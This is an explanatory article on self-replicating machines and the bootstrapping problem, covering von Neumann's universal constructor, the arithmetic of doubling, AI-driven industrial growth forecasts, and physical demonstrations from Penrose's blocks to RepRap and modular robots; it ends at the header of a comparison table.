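# Self-replicating machines and the bootstrapping problem for AI-driven physical production

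## What is a self-replicating machine, and what is the bootstrapping problem?

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines working together, that builds a working copy of itself. Living things do this too. Engineers have made devices that assemble copies of themselves from parts someone else prepared, but nobody has built one that starts from raw materials. Such a machine would have to mine ore, refine metal, cut parts, make its own electronics and put everything together, and it would also have to make the other machines that each of those jobs requires. Self-replicating machines are of interest because, if the copies also make copies, both the number of machines and their total output double repeatedly.

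Writers often use "replication" and "reproduction" interchangeably. Freitas and Merkle's survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) uses "reproduction" for copying that allows inherited variation, as in biology, and "replication" for copying to a fixed design. Industrial proposals nearly always mean replication in this sense. Taylor and Dorin's history *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020) notes that people working on replicators for manufacturing usually regard evolution in their machines as a danger to design out.

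In a 1955 article quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the mathematician John Kemeny pointed out that if reproduction meant creation out of nothing, even human beings could not reproduce. An organism makes another like itself "out of inert matter surrounding it". How impressive that is depends on what the surrounding matter is.

### What the machine starts from

Feedstock is the material a replicator takes in, and it can be anything from nearly complete machines to dirt.

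Self-replication is easiest when the feedstock is finished modules. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, gives the example of a long row of industrial robots that are complete except that all but the first lack a fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. This meets the definition because one working robot has become two, but whoever built the row did almost all of the work.

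Copying itself from finished parts is harder for a machine. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine moving about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions on a memory tape, and either joins it to the growing copy or throws it back if it is the wrong one. When the body is complete, the machine copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on. The machine needs an arm, a way of recognising parts and a program, but no lathe or mine, because the sea already contains every component it needs.

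The NASA study proposed a development programme that included a stage in which a robot arm would receive only bulk metal, such as ingots, bars and sheets. To build another arm, it would need machine tools to cut and shape the metal. Those tools would then be part of the system, so they would have to make their own parts as well as the arm's. The study predicted that this would be much harder than assembly.

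Ore, air and water are the hardest feedstock for a replicator. The mathematician Edward Moore designed one on paper that would use them, and called it an artificial living plant (Moore, 1956). It would stand on the seashore, powered by sunlight, and take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from the sea, and silicon and possibly iron from the beach. From these elements it would make wires, gears, screws, relays, pipes and tanks, and assemble them into a second plant. A replicator that starts from these raw materials must also make its own refining equipment and every chemical that the refining uses up.

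The four cases differ mainly in how ordered the supplies already are. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difficulty of a replication task by the length of the shortest program that can do it. People fall somewhere in the middle by that measure. They estimate that describing a 100-kilogram body atom by atom would take about 10<sup>28</sup> bits. The chromosomes hold about 10<sup>10</sup> bits, and a richly ordered planet supplies the rest. For a factory that starts from raw lunar soil, they put the program at no more than roughly 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Storing that much was already possible in 1980, so memory was never the main obstacle.

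### The chain of machines behind a machine

Making a machine requires other machines, which themselves require others, until the chain returns to machines already in it. This circular dependence is the bootstrapping problem. A system that copies itself from raw materials has to contain every machine in the loop, and someone has to get the first such system running.

A ball bearing consists of two steel rings with hardened steel balls between them, which let a shaft turn with little friction. Most electric motors and robot joints contain bearings of some kind. The balls start as steel wire, which a press cuts and squeezes into rough spheres. A furnace hardens them, and grinding machines make them round to well under a thousandth of a millimetre. The grinding wheels consist of very hard grains, often aluminium oxide, in a glassy bond that sets in a kiln. Manufacturers make the aluminium oxide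 grains by melting bauxite in an electric arc furnace at around 2,000 °C. Arc furnaces, which steelmakers also use, need a lining of heat-resistant brick to keep the shell from melting. Many of these bricks are magnesia, a mineral that brickmakers crush, press into shape and fire at well over 1,500 °C. Linings wear out, so brickmakers have to keep making new bricks. The crusher, the kiln fans and the pumps that drive the press all turn on bearings.

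That chain leaves out other branches, such as the chromium in the steel, the graphite electrodes in the furnace and the instruments that measure its temperature. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the same problem from the designer's side. Each task the factory can't do requires another machine, and building that machine may involve more tasks the factory can't do. The list of parts stays finite only if each part, on average, adds fewer than one new part.

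For industry as a whole, the list is plainly finite, because the world's machines, with people running them, already make all the world's machines. Craftsmen started this loop by making early machine tools by hand, with files and scrapers, and then using those tools to make more accurate ones. Nobody has settled how much of industry a replicator could leave out. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

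A replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy or information that it supplies for itself. Imported parts, which hobbyists call vitamins, are the ones it cannot make. The NASA study's list of likely imports included microelectronics, precision instruments and ball bearings. A seed is the first set of machines from which a replicating system grows, such as the 100 tons of equipment that the study proposed to land on the Moon.

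### One machine or a whole industry

Moore's plant is a single machine that copies itself. For readers who find that hard to imagine, Taylor and Dorin suggest considering a group of different machines that together build a copy of every machine in the group, so that no member has to copy itself. For example, a lathe cuts a shaft for a furnace's fan, and the furnace melts steel for the next lathe.

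The difference answers an old objection to machine replication, which Freitas and Gilbreath report. The objection is that machines can only produce things simpler than themselves, because an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. That is true of cars, but an industry can make assembly lines if it also contains the machines that build them.

A set of factories has practical advantages over a self-contained replicator, which has to fit every process into one machine and would leave most of its equipment idle most of the time. In a set, each plant specialises and runs at an efficient size, so one steelworks can serve thousands of machine shops. However, a complete set may cover many sites, and nobody can ship it as a package.

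In forecasts about AI, the self-replicating machine is the whole set of factories. The forecasts describe an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical production grows rapidly. It would begin with existing mines, steelworks and chip factories, where AI and robots would take over from the people who run them, so nobody would need to invent a compact machine that copies itself from sand. Industry as a whole already makes all the parts it needs, so the open questions are whether machines can do the human share of the work and whether every part of the system can grow at the same pace. If most of the system can double in a year but one essential plant takes five, that plant will soon limit the growth of the rest.

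### The arithmetic of doubling

If every machine builds one copy in a fixed time and all the copies do the same, the population doubles each period. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, twenty by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. Moore used this to explain why someone would build a replicator when an ordinary automatic factory is much simpler to design. The factory produces goods at a constant rate, whereas artificial plants that copied themselves once a year would number more than a billion after 30 years.

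For an economy, or any large population of machines that do not all finish their copies on the same day, it is easier to treat growth as continuous. A population that starts at N<sub>0</sub> and grows at a continuous rate r has the size

N(t) = N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>rt</sup>

after time t. The doubling time T is the time at which e<sup>rT</sup> equals 2. Taking logarithms gives T = ln 2 / r, or 0.693 divided by r. At 7% a year the doubling time is just under ten years, and ten doublings take about a century. At 69.3% a year the doubling time is one year and the same thousandfold growth takes a decade. A continuous rate is slightly different from the annual percentage in economic statistics: output that grows by a fraction g over a year has a continuous rate of ln(1 + g), so a continuous 69.3% is the same as growth of 100% over the year.

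A population of self-replicating machines can double in less time than one machine needs to build a copy, if the machines work together. Suppose a unit needs a year to copy itself. If each unit works alone, the population doubles yearly. But if k units pool their work on one copy at a time, the next unit is ready after 1/k of a year and can start helping at once. The continuous growth rate then approaches 1 a year, so the population doubles in 0.693 years, or about eight months, and grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2. Freitas and Gilbreath tabulate both cases for their lunar factory.

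Neither curve can continue forever. The NASA study cites a geometrical argument that identical units packed side by side on flat ground can keep doubling only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, the units in the middle have no free edge to build on, and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. Roads and supply lines through the interior would postpone the slowdown until the replicators ran out of land, ore or energy.

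### Early history of the idea

Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. He thought that people were creating their own successors, and that machines, which still depended on people to feed and repair them, might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he argued that a machine need not copy itself without help to count as reproducing. He gave the example of red clover, whose reproductive system includes the bumblebee. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, credits the novel with exploring how groups of unlike machines might reproduce collectively, which is close to what forecasters now have in mind. Taylor has since drawn attention to an earlier writer on the subject, John Adolphus Etzler, a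 German-born inventor and utopian who wrote in the 1830s and 1840s.

Von Neumann turned the speculation into theory with his universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine whose description it is given, using available parts. Few people who had not attended his lectures knew of the work until Kemeny described it in *Scientific American* in 1955. Moore's article appeared in the same magazine a year later, and Freitas and Merkle consider it the first known proposal for using such machines in the real world. Moore doubted that anyone would ever build von Neumann's device, which had no purpose except as a demonstration. He instead proposed plants that their owners would harvest for materials such as magnesium, much as farmers harvest cotton, and suggested making the machines migrate, like lemmings, to a convenient place for collection. In the summer of 1980, a team convened by NASA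 spent about ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara studying automation in space, and sketched a factory on the Moon that would use the soil around it to grow and copy itself.

### Why AI revives the question

The NASA team listed information as a requirement alongside matter and energy, because a replicating system has to direct every step of its own construction. If the computers of the day could not do this, people could direct the work from Earth by remote control, or even live in the factory. "Manned machine economies can also self-replicate," the team wrote, and present-day industry is an example.

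In a paper from the same project, Freitas and Zachary (1981) illustrate the state of automation at the time with a system at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, where one central computer ran six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor staffed each shift, while manual methods would have needed about 30 operators. Freitas and Zachary expected that a user would eventually state what a product had to do and a computer would make the remaining design decisions. Until then, people with years of training had to design the parts, plan the work and handle situations the programs did not cover.

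The need for those people limits growth. If the number of factories doubles every year, the number of engineers, toolmakers and technicians must double too, but the human population took nearly half a century to grow from four billion to eight billion. Better automation lets the same workforce support more factories, but as long as each new factory needs even a few skilled people, the supply of people will eventually limit how fast the number of factories can grow.

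AI is making skilled control cheaper, and the supply of control can grow with the machinery because another copy of a trained model costs only the computer it runs on and the electricity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, would remove the need for human minds in production. It would still need actuators, the motors and other devices that turn energy into controlled motion, to do the work of human hands. Because AI runs on chips, a factory system that relied on it would have to import more of them as it grew or replicate the chip factories too.

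## What did von Neumann prove about machines that copy themselves?

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, John von Neumann described a logical organisation that would let a machine build a copy of itself. In his design, a machine and a set of instructions together produce a second machine and a second set of instructions. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) contains the 1949 lectures and a later manuscript, which the logician Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann died in 1957.

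### The puzzle

Organisms routinely produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become far more complex. This conflicts with the old objection that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, which applies to instructions as well as hardware. Von Neumann argued that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry the description out. By that reasoning, complexity should fall with each generation, and no machine could build its equal.

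A machine that works from a description needs a description of itself to copy itself, and it has to carry that description with it. A complete description would then have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann quantified this problem for machines drawn on a grid. His square-by-square description of a machine that fills a rectangle of n squares takes up at least 2n + 12 squares, so it can't fit inside the rectangle.

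### How the machine copies itself

Von Neumann's solution has three machines and a tape. D(X) is a tape that describes some machine X. The universal constructor A builds X when given D(X), using up the tape as it goes. The copier B makes two copies of any tape without interpreting it, much as a photocopier copies a page. The controller C switches A and B on and off.

Suppose that the combined machine A + B + C receives the tape D(X). C first has B turn the tape into two copies. It then has A build X from one copy, which A uses up. Finally, C attaches the remaining copy to X and releases the pair. Leaving out the parent machine, the result is

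(A + B + C) + D(X) → X + D(X).

This holds for every X, so X can be A + B + C itself:

(A + B + C) + D(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + D(A + B + C).

The right-hand side is the same as the left, so the machine and its tape have produced another machine with another tape. The regress never starts, because the tape describes only the machine, not itself. B makes the new machine's tape by copying the old one mark by mark. The description is therefore used twice, as instructions for A to follow and as text for B to copy. The designer can specify A, B and C completely before choosing X, so the argument is not circular either.

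Burks added that B must make three copies of the tape for the number of machines that can reproduce to double. A uses one copy and the offspring takes another, so if B makes only two, the parent has none left and cannot reproduce again.

Von Neumann thought that a machine that tried to copy itself by inspecting its own parts, instead of reading a tape, would probably fail. To find out what a working part does, the machine has to send signals into it, and these could set off other parts and change the thing it is trying to copy. A tape stays the same while the machine reads it. He also suspected that self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes. In the 1970s, Richard Laing showed that self-inspection can work by designing abstract machines that reproduce this way, but the tape remains the simpler method.

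### A program that prints itself, and DNA

A programmer who wants a program to print its own text faces the same regress. The obvious attempt is a command to print something in quotation marks, but the quotation would have to contain the command, the quotation marks and itself. The solution also works in English. Anyone who obeys the following line will write out exactly that line:

> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

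The words outside the quotation marks correspond to the machine and the words inside to the tape. Writing the quoted words plainly gives a new machine, and writing them in quotation marks gives a new tape. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

```
x = 'x = {!r}; print(x.format(x))'; print(x.format(x))
```

The computer stores the quoted text under the name x. The final command prints that text, replacing {!r} with a copy of x in quotation marks. The output matches the program character for character.

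Living cells also use the same DNA in two ways. To make a protein, a cell transcribes a gene into RNA, and a ribosome reads the RNA three letters at a time and joins the corresponding amino acids into a chain. Before the cell divides, different enzymes copy all of its DNA, regardless of what it codes for. The transcription and translation machinery corresponds to A, the copying enzymes to B, and the system that times these events to C. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) calls the transcription and translation machinery "a realization of the universal constructor". Von Neumann described his scheme several years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

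The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1944 that chromosomes were both the plan and the builder. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote the biologist Sydney Brenner's objection that the genetic text contains only a description of the builder. DNA by itself makes nothing, and each new cell inherits working ribosomes and enzymes from its parent. Von Neumann's tape specifies every part of the machine, but he thought that a gene, which acts inside an existing organism, probably needs to supply only "a few cues".

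### From floating parts to a grid

Von Neumann first imagined his machine in the sea of spare parts. Burks called this version the kinematic model because it deals with movement. In lectures in June 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds of part. Four handle signals. One passes a signal on if any input is active, one does so only if two inputs are active together, one lets an input block a signal, and one is a source of signals. The other four are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when a signal reaches it, a device that welds parts together and a device that cuts them apart. The machine identifies a part by touching it with two probes. A signalling part carries a pulse from one probe to the other, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. The tape is a zigzag chain of girders, where an extra girder sticking out at a joint represents a one and its absence represents a zero.

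Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains that this version was hard to turn into a proof because a proof needs exact rules for how parts drift, touch and join. Such rules would be complicated, yet still too far from real mechanics to teach anyone much about it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid instead.

The result was a cellular automaton, an infinite grid of square cells that all update together at each time step. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Sixteen represent wires, which can be ordinary or special, point in any of four directions, and either carry a pulse or not. Four represent junctions, which combine and split signals. The last eight are temporary states that a blank cell passes through as it becomes a wire or junction.

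The machine builds by sending pulses to a blank cell. Four pulses in a row turn the cell into a junction, and one pulse followed by four silent ticks turns it into an ordinary wire that points right. A pulse from a special wire turns an ordinary wire blank again, so the machine can also erase. To copy itself, the machine extends an arm of wire cells into an empty region and builds the new machine two rows at a time. Then it sends the new machine a starting pulse and withdraws the arm. The tape gives the position, width and height of the new machine, followed by the state of each cell.

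Everything the arm places has to stay inactive until construction is finished, because a half-built machine that started running could wreck the rest. The constructor therefore places cells in only ten of the 29 states, and it is universal only for machines that can start from rest. Burks gives an example of a nine-cell block that no machine in this grid could build.

### The proof and its completion

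The theorem is that the 29-state grid can contain a machine that both copies itself and carries out any computation possible on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. The proof is by construction, so it depends on somebody producing a working design.

Von Neumann did not finish the design. He began the manuscript in September 1952 and seems to have stopped during 1953, before completing the unit that reads and writes the tape. The manuscript also contained mistakes. For example, he calculated that one signal channel would be 239 cells high when it needed more than 300, which upset the timing of signals elsewhere. Burks corrected the errors, finished the tape unit and outlined the part that does the building, and James Thatcher worked out a full design. Von Neumann also planned a version in continuous space, based on diffusion equations, but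 never wrote it.

Computers later let people check the idea cell by cell. In 1995 Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published a complete self-copying machine in a grid with 32 states. The three states they added to von Neumann's 29 made it easier for signals to cross. The machine occupied 6,329 cells and its tape another 145,315, and one copy took about 63 billion ticks. That is two years at 1,000 ticks a second, and they had not seen the machine finish a copy when they published. Faster software has since cut the time to minutes. In 2008 William Buckley published machines that copy themselves under the original 29-state rules, so von Neumann's claim holds in the system he chose. One of these machines has 18,589 cells and a tape of almost 295,000.

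Edgar Codd showed in the 1960s that eight states per cell are enough for a universal constructor that can copy itself, but he did not produce a complete layout. Tim Hutton fixed some small errors in Codd's design and completed the layout in 2009, using about 283 million cells. John Devore had already designed a machine of about 95,000 cells in 1973 by slightly modifying Codd's rules, so the larger size came mostly from Codd's layout and not from having so few states.

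A machine that only has to copy itself can be much smaller than von Neumann's. In 1984 Christopher Langton published a loop of 86 cells that, like von Neumann's machine, uses its description twice, once to build and once to copy. The review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) calls it probably the most famous of his cellular automata. Langton's loop can only make another loop. Von Neumann's machine is large because it can build any machine that starts from rest, and this general ability would also make a replicator useful as a factory.

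### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann wanted to know how complicated things could come from simpler ones. He proposed that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build things as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process "can become explosive".

Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean how difficult a machine's tasks can be, but he admitted that he could not define it properly. He guessed that a machine built from a dozen or two kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the complexity threshold for self-replication. The smallest universal constructors since built in 32-state grids have about 13,000 cells, including the tape. That suggests his guess was too high, although a grid cell is not equivalent to a girder or a muscle, and the count depends on which parts the designer treats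 as basic.

The same design shows how a machine can build something more complicated than itself. Let F be any extra machine, such as a computer or a lathe, and put its description on the tape along with the rest:

Von Neumann showed that a machine can build a more complex machine that can then copy itself. His design combines a constructor A, which builds a machine from its description, a copier B, which duplicates the description, and a controller C, which runs A and B and gives the copied description to the new machine. If D(X) is the description of machine X, and F is any extra machinery that A can build, then (A + B + C) + D(A + B + C + F) → (A + B + C + F) + D(A + B + C + F). The original machine lacks F, but the new one has F and a full description of itself, so it can reproduce itself with F included.

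The offspring has F, which the parent lacked. But the parent's tape already held the plans for F, so one can fairly object that no new complexity has appeared. Lasting growth in complexity therefore requires the tape itself to change.

Von Neumann considered what would happen if one element changed at random. A change in the working parts of A, B or C will usually prevent the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the section of the tape that describes A, B or C results in an offspring that is usually sterile. A change in the section that describes F results in an offspring that has a modified F and can still reproduce, and its descendants inherit the modification. He compared these cases to lethal and heritable mutations in biology. Heritable change also distinguishes his machines from crystals, which make more of themselves in a trivial sense.

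*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, notes that some accounts of von Neumann's work neglect his interest in evolution. But he did not show that his machines would evolve. He left open what it would mean for one machine to be more efficient than another, and natural selection would work poorly on his grid. A machine needs empty space around it to build in, and if two populations grow into each other, machines in both will probably malfunction.

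The logician John Myhill proved that machines can improve with each generation in at least one precise sense, their ability to prove mathematical theorems. His paper *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* appears in *Essays on Cellular Automata* (Burks, 1970). Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and he gave a mechanical way to write one down. A machine that lists everything that follows from its axioms, and has access to its own description, can therefore find a true statement that it will never prove and build an offspring with that statement as an additional axiom. The offspring can prove everything its parent can, plus the new statement, and can improve on itself in the same way when it builds its own offspring, so the sequence can continue forever.

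Myhill's result refutes the claim that machines must degenerate from one generation to the next, but it does not imply that a factory can design a better factory. The rule for improving is part of the first machine's design, so no mutation or selection takes place. A single machine could also simulate the whole line of descendants and list every theorem that any of them would prove.

### What the proof assumes

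Von Neumann said that by starting the kinematic model from ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. The grid model assumes even more, because a few pulses turn any blank cell into a working component and nothing runs out. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) summarises universal construction as an instruction plus a machine yielding another machine, and suggests that a 3D printer could be the constructor, but its formula has no term for the material the printer uses. Von Neumann dealt with the supply of inputs only in a separate model of an expanding economy.

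Von Neumann also left energy out of the kinematic model and considered adding a battery later as another kind of part. In the grid model, pulses use no energy however far they travel.

The proof also assumes that every component works perfectly. When the 1995 machine copies itself, roughly 150,000 cells each update 63 billion times, or about 10<sup>16</sup> updates in total, and one error in the wrong place can ruin the copy. Von Neumann calculated that a computer of his day, with 5,000 vacuum tubes, could run for seven hours between errors only if each tube failed less than about once in 10<sup>13</sup> operations, and he said real tubes were not that reliable. His self-copying machine neither works around faults nor repairs them, whereas organisms survive by working around most faults and repairing some.

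The proof therefore removes the logical objection to self-copying machines. Builders of physical replicators can use von Neumann's scheme for the instructions, but they still have to solve the engineering problems of finding or making the parts, powering the machine and controlling errors.

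## What have real self-copying machines managed so far?

Since the 1950s, people have built machines that copy themselves. Some assemble a complete copy from finished modules. The RepRap 3D printer makes many of its own parts from plastic, but people have to assemble them. No machine has yet both made all its own parts and assembled them.

### Blocks, trains and frog cells

The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger built some of the simplest physical replicators in the late 1950s. They cut wooden blocks in two shapes with interlocking edges, set them in a row and shook the row from side to side. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) compares the shaking to Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles in a liquid. Loose blocks bump into each other without hooking together. If the experimenter adds a hooked pair, its tilt makes neighbouring blocks tilt too, and these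 hook together in the same arrangement. A pair joined the other way round also produces copies of itself. Each new pair therefore copies one bit of information, and the copying continues until the loose blocks run out.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) lists the chemist Homer Jacobson's model railway beside Penrose's blocks as an early physical replicator. Two types of carriage, heads and tails, circulated on a loop of track with several sidings. A head and a tail parked together on one siding counted as an organism. Their circuits switched a passing head and then a passing tail into the next siding, which made a second organism. This could continue until the sidings were full. Most of the apparatus, including the track and the switches, was part of the surroundings and was not copied.

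Xenobots are small clusters of living frog cells that swim by beating the hair-like cilia on their surface. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues put some in a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog stem cells. The xenobots pushed loose cells into piles, and over about five days the larger piles grew cilia and began to swim. Brown's announcement, *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, calls xenobots the first self-replicating living robots.

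The process usually died out after a generation or two. The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to search simulated body shapes and found a C shape that gathered cells more effectively. Lines that began with C-shaped parents lasted up to four generations. The team had to supply fresh cells each time, and the offspring were round, so they did not inherit the C shape. The xenobots also did little of the construction, because every loose cell already had a full genome and could stick to its neighbours and grow cilia. The parents only had to push the cells together.

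### Robots that assemble robots

In the most recent demonstration, from Columbia University, *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a module with two motors, a battery, a microcontroller, and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a robot called a trilobite, and five make one called a seal. An operator steered the parent by remote control until it had picked up as many loose modules as it already contained. The new modules folded into shape, and a programmed movement pulled the two bodies apart. The parent kept all its original modules, so the team compares the process to budding rather than cell division. The process worked once for each shape, and nobody has tested whether an offspring can make another robot.

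Earlier work in the same laboratory gives an idea of how much the operator contributes. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) used motorised rods 28 cm long that can lengthen by half and connect through magnets. Six rods form a tetrahedron, and a seventh can serve as its walking stick. One of these seven-rod robots stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted the joint between two flat groups of rods, which then closed into a second tetrahedron. This took about ten minutes. The team needed 61 trials to find a set-up that worked, and the final version succeeded in three of ten attempts. The new robot had only six rods, so it was not an exact copy until it found a seventh to use as a walking stick.

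People controlled the rods from a keyboard throughout. In a separate simulation without a helper robot, Wyder and colleagues gave six loose rods random commands to see what would form by chance. All six joined into a flat shape in 44% of 2,000 runs, each 20 minutes long, but no run produced a tetrahedron. They argue that more runs would eventually have produced one.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) want robots to copy themselves so that they can build large structures faster. Suppose a robot has to build a cube L blocks wide. The cube contains L<sup>3</sup> blocks, and the robot carries each one a distance roughly proportional to L, so the total time grows as L<sup>4</sup>. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, calculate that the time grows only as L<sup>3</sup> if the robot first builds about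 L copies of itself. If some of the new robots are larger and carry larger blocks, the time grows as L<sup>2</sup>.

The robots described in MIT News' *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* copied themselves only in simulation, because the magnetic joints between real modules were too weak. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the laboratory that built them, said in the article that the team could "almost — but not quite" have one robot make another that walks away.

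In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024), Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnets with solder, which heaters in the modules can melt. One inchworm-like robot then assembled a second from eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. Towards the end, the first robot could no longer reach the top of the second, so the unfinished robot bent over to bring the next joint within reach. Each joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool, so the seven joints need at least 42 minutes. A person handed over every module and wired up the power, and a central computer planned the movements.

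The robot was not very reliable. In a walking test, 7.1% of its steps failed, mostly because it could not detect a missed step. At that rate, it has a slightly less than even chance of taking ten good steps in a row. In *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Kyaw and colleagues (2025) present a newer inchworm robot that assembles metre-scale objects such as a small bench, but they have not shown it assembling another robot.

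In an older demonstration, a robot built a copy of itself without anyone steering it or handing it parts one by one. Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues (2005, *Self-reproducing machines*) made the robot from fist-sized cubes called molecubes, each cut diagonally into two halves that swivel. Each cube contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, according to Weiss in *Science News*. A stack of four cubes bends over, picks up a new cube from a feeding point, puts it in place and goes back for another. The growing copy also bends to help with its own construction. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that one copy takes two and a half minutes.

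People refilled the feeding points, and the table supplied power through metal contacts. People had also programmed the replication instructions into every cube's microprocessor beforehand, so the parent did not have to copy them, as von Neumann's copier would.

In 2003, Jackrit Suthakorn and others in Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built what Jones and colleagues call the first semi-autonomous self-replicating robot. It assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds from a small set of prefabricated subsystems, with the help of three assembly stations. The stations were part of the surroundings, so someone would have to build more of them for the robot to work elsewhere.

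Matthew Moses tried simpler parts in a 2002 master's project at the University of New Mexico. His machine was an arm that moved along three straight axes, built from 16 types of snap-together part. He designed it to assemble a copy of itself from a supply of these parts, but the structure was not stiff enough, and the machine needed outside help to finish.

### A printer that makes its own parts

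Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, began RepRap to develop a printer that would make a kit of parts for another printer, which people would then assemble. He divided the work this way because machines can make the same part accurately many times, which people cannot do by hand, but struggle with assembly that a small child would find easy. Jones and colleagues compare the arrangement to Butler's red clover, which needs bumblebees to reproduce. People take the place of the bumblebee, and the nectar is the other useful things the printer can make for them.

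RepRap melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers through a nozzle half a millimetre wide. The team chose printing because it needs very little force. Machines that cut metal need heavy, rigid bases, which a small machine would struggle to make. The team also ruled out printing methods that use lasers or inkjet heads, because a printer was unlikely to make those parts itself.

The first version, called Darwin, has a box-shaped frame of threaded steel rods. Printed parts join the rods and form much of the mechanism that feeds the filament. The owner has to buy the rods, nuts, bolts, motors, drive belts and electronics, and the brass nozzle has to be machined. A commercial 3D printer made the plastic parts for the first Darwin, which then printed a set for a second. People assembled the second machine, and on 29 May 2008 it finished its first product, a belt tensioner for its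 own use.

Copies do not get less accurate with each generation, because whoever assembles a machine can adjust it with screws until it prints as precisely as its parent. That requires measuring instruments, usually digital callipers, which RepRap doesn't make. Printing is also slow. The second version, Mendel, contains 1,110 millilitres of printed parts and produces about 19 millilitres of finished part an hour, so a full set takes about 58 hours to print, not including assembly.

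### How much of itself does RepRap make?

The usual figure for the share of a self-copying machine's parts that were printed is 48%. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, calculated this by counting the parts in the first copy, excluding fasteners (nuts, bolts and washers). Fasteners make up 73% of all the parts, so including them lowers the printed share to 13% (48% of the remaining 27%).

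An assessment of what a RepRap needs from the rest of industry should include bolts, because the machine that people built does not work without them. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, since they made the early design easy to take apart and modify, and Jones and colleagues note that glue could replace them in a simpler machine.

The 48% figure counts motors and electronics among the parts the printer can't make, but it treats each bought component as one part, so a motor counts as much as a plastic bracket. A motor contains copper windings, magnets, a steel shaft and bearings, and a microcontroller contains many thousands of transistors. Counting these separately would make the printed share very small.

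The printed share of the machine is different again when measured by weight. RepRap owners often print with polylactic acid, which weighs about 1.25 grams per millilitre. Even if Mendel's printed parts were made of completely solid polylactic acid, they would weigh about 1.4 kg, or a fifth of the 7 kg machine.

None of these figures includes assembly. Foresight Institute's *Feynman’s Path to Nanotech (part 3)* describes RepRap as "about a quarter" of a self-replicating machine, because it makes half its parts and making parts is about half the problem. The even split between making and assembling parts is a rough guess, but counting assembly at all lowers the figure.

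Better designs can raise the share of its own parts that a machine can print. Some Mendel owners replaced the rolling bearings with plain ones that the machine can print, which raised the share, excluding fasteners, from 48% to 57%. The RepRap project's website later gave a figure of 70%. Sells expected that a redesign could reach 67%, and that new tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic could eventually reach 94%. The remaining 6% would include motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics, all of which the printer needs to work.

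The filament is also an import, though a less difficult one. It is made of polylactic acid, which comes from plant starch, and Jones and colleagues suggest that someone with a small crop could make it at home. The hardest step is drying the lactic acid until it contains less than one part of water in ten million.

The number of RepRaps and related machines grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling roughly every three months. But Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of these had come from other RepRaps. Some owners printed parts for other people, but many people bought machines from companies that used laser cutters, or had the parts made on commercial printers.

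RepRap's free designs helped create an industry of cheap 3D printers, but those printers normally came from ordinary factories rather than from self-copying. A contributor wrote in Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) that hardly any RepRap owners print other printers. A mass-produced machine costs much less than printing one set of parts and buying the rest separately.

### More finished feedstock, more complete copying

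The table orders the demonstrations roughly by how much of the work the machine did. People prepared the feedstock in every case, so the last column covers only the help they gave during copying.

| Replicator | Feedstock | Part types | Time per copy | Generations of copies | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
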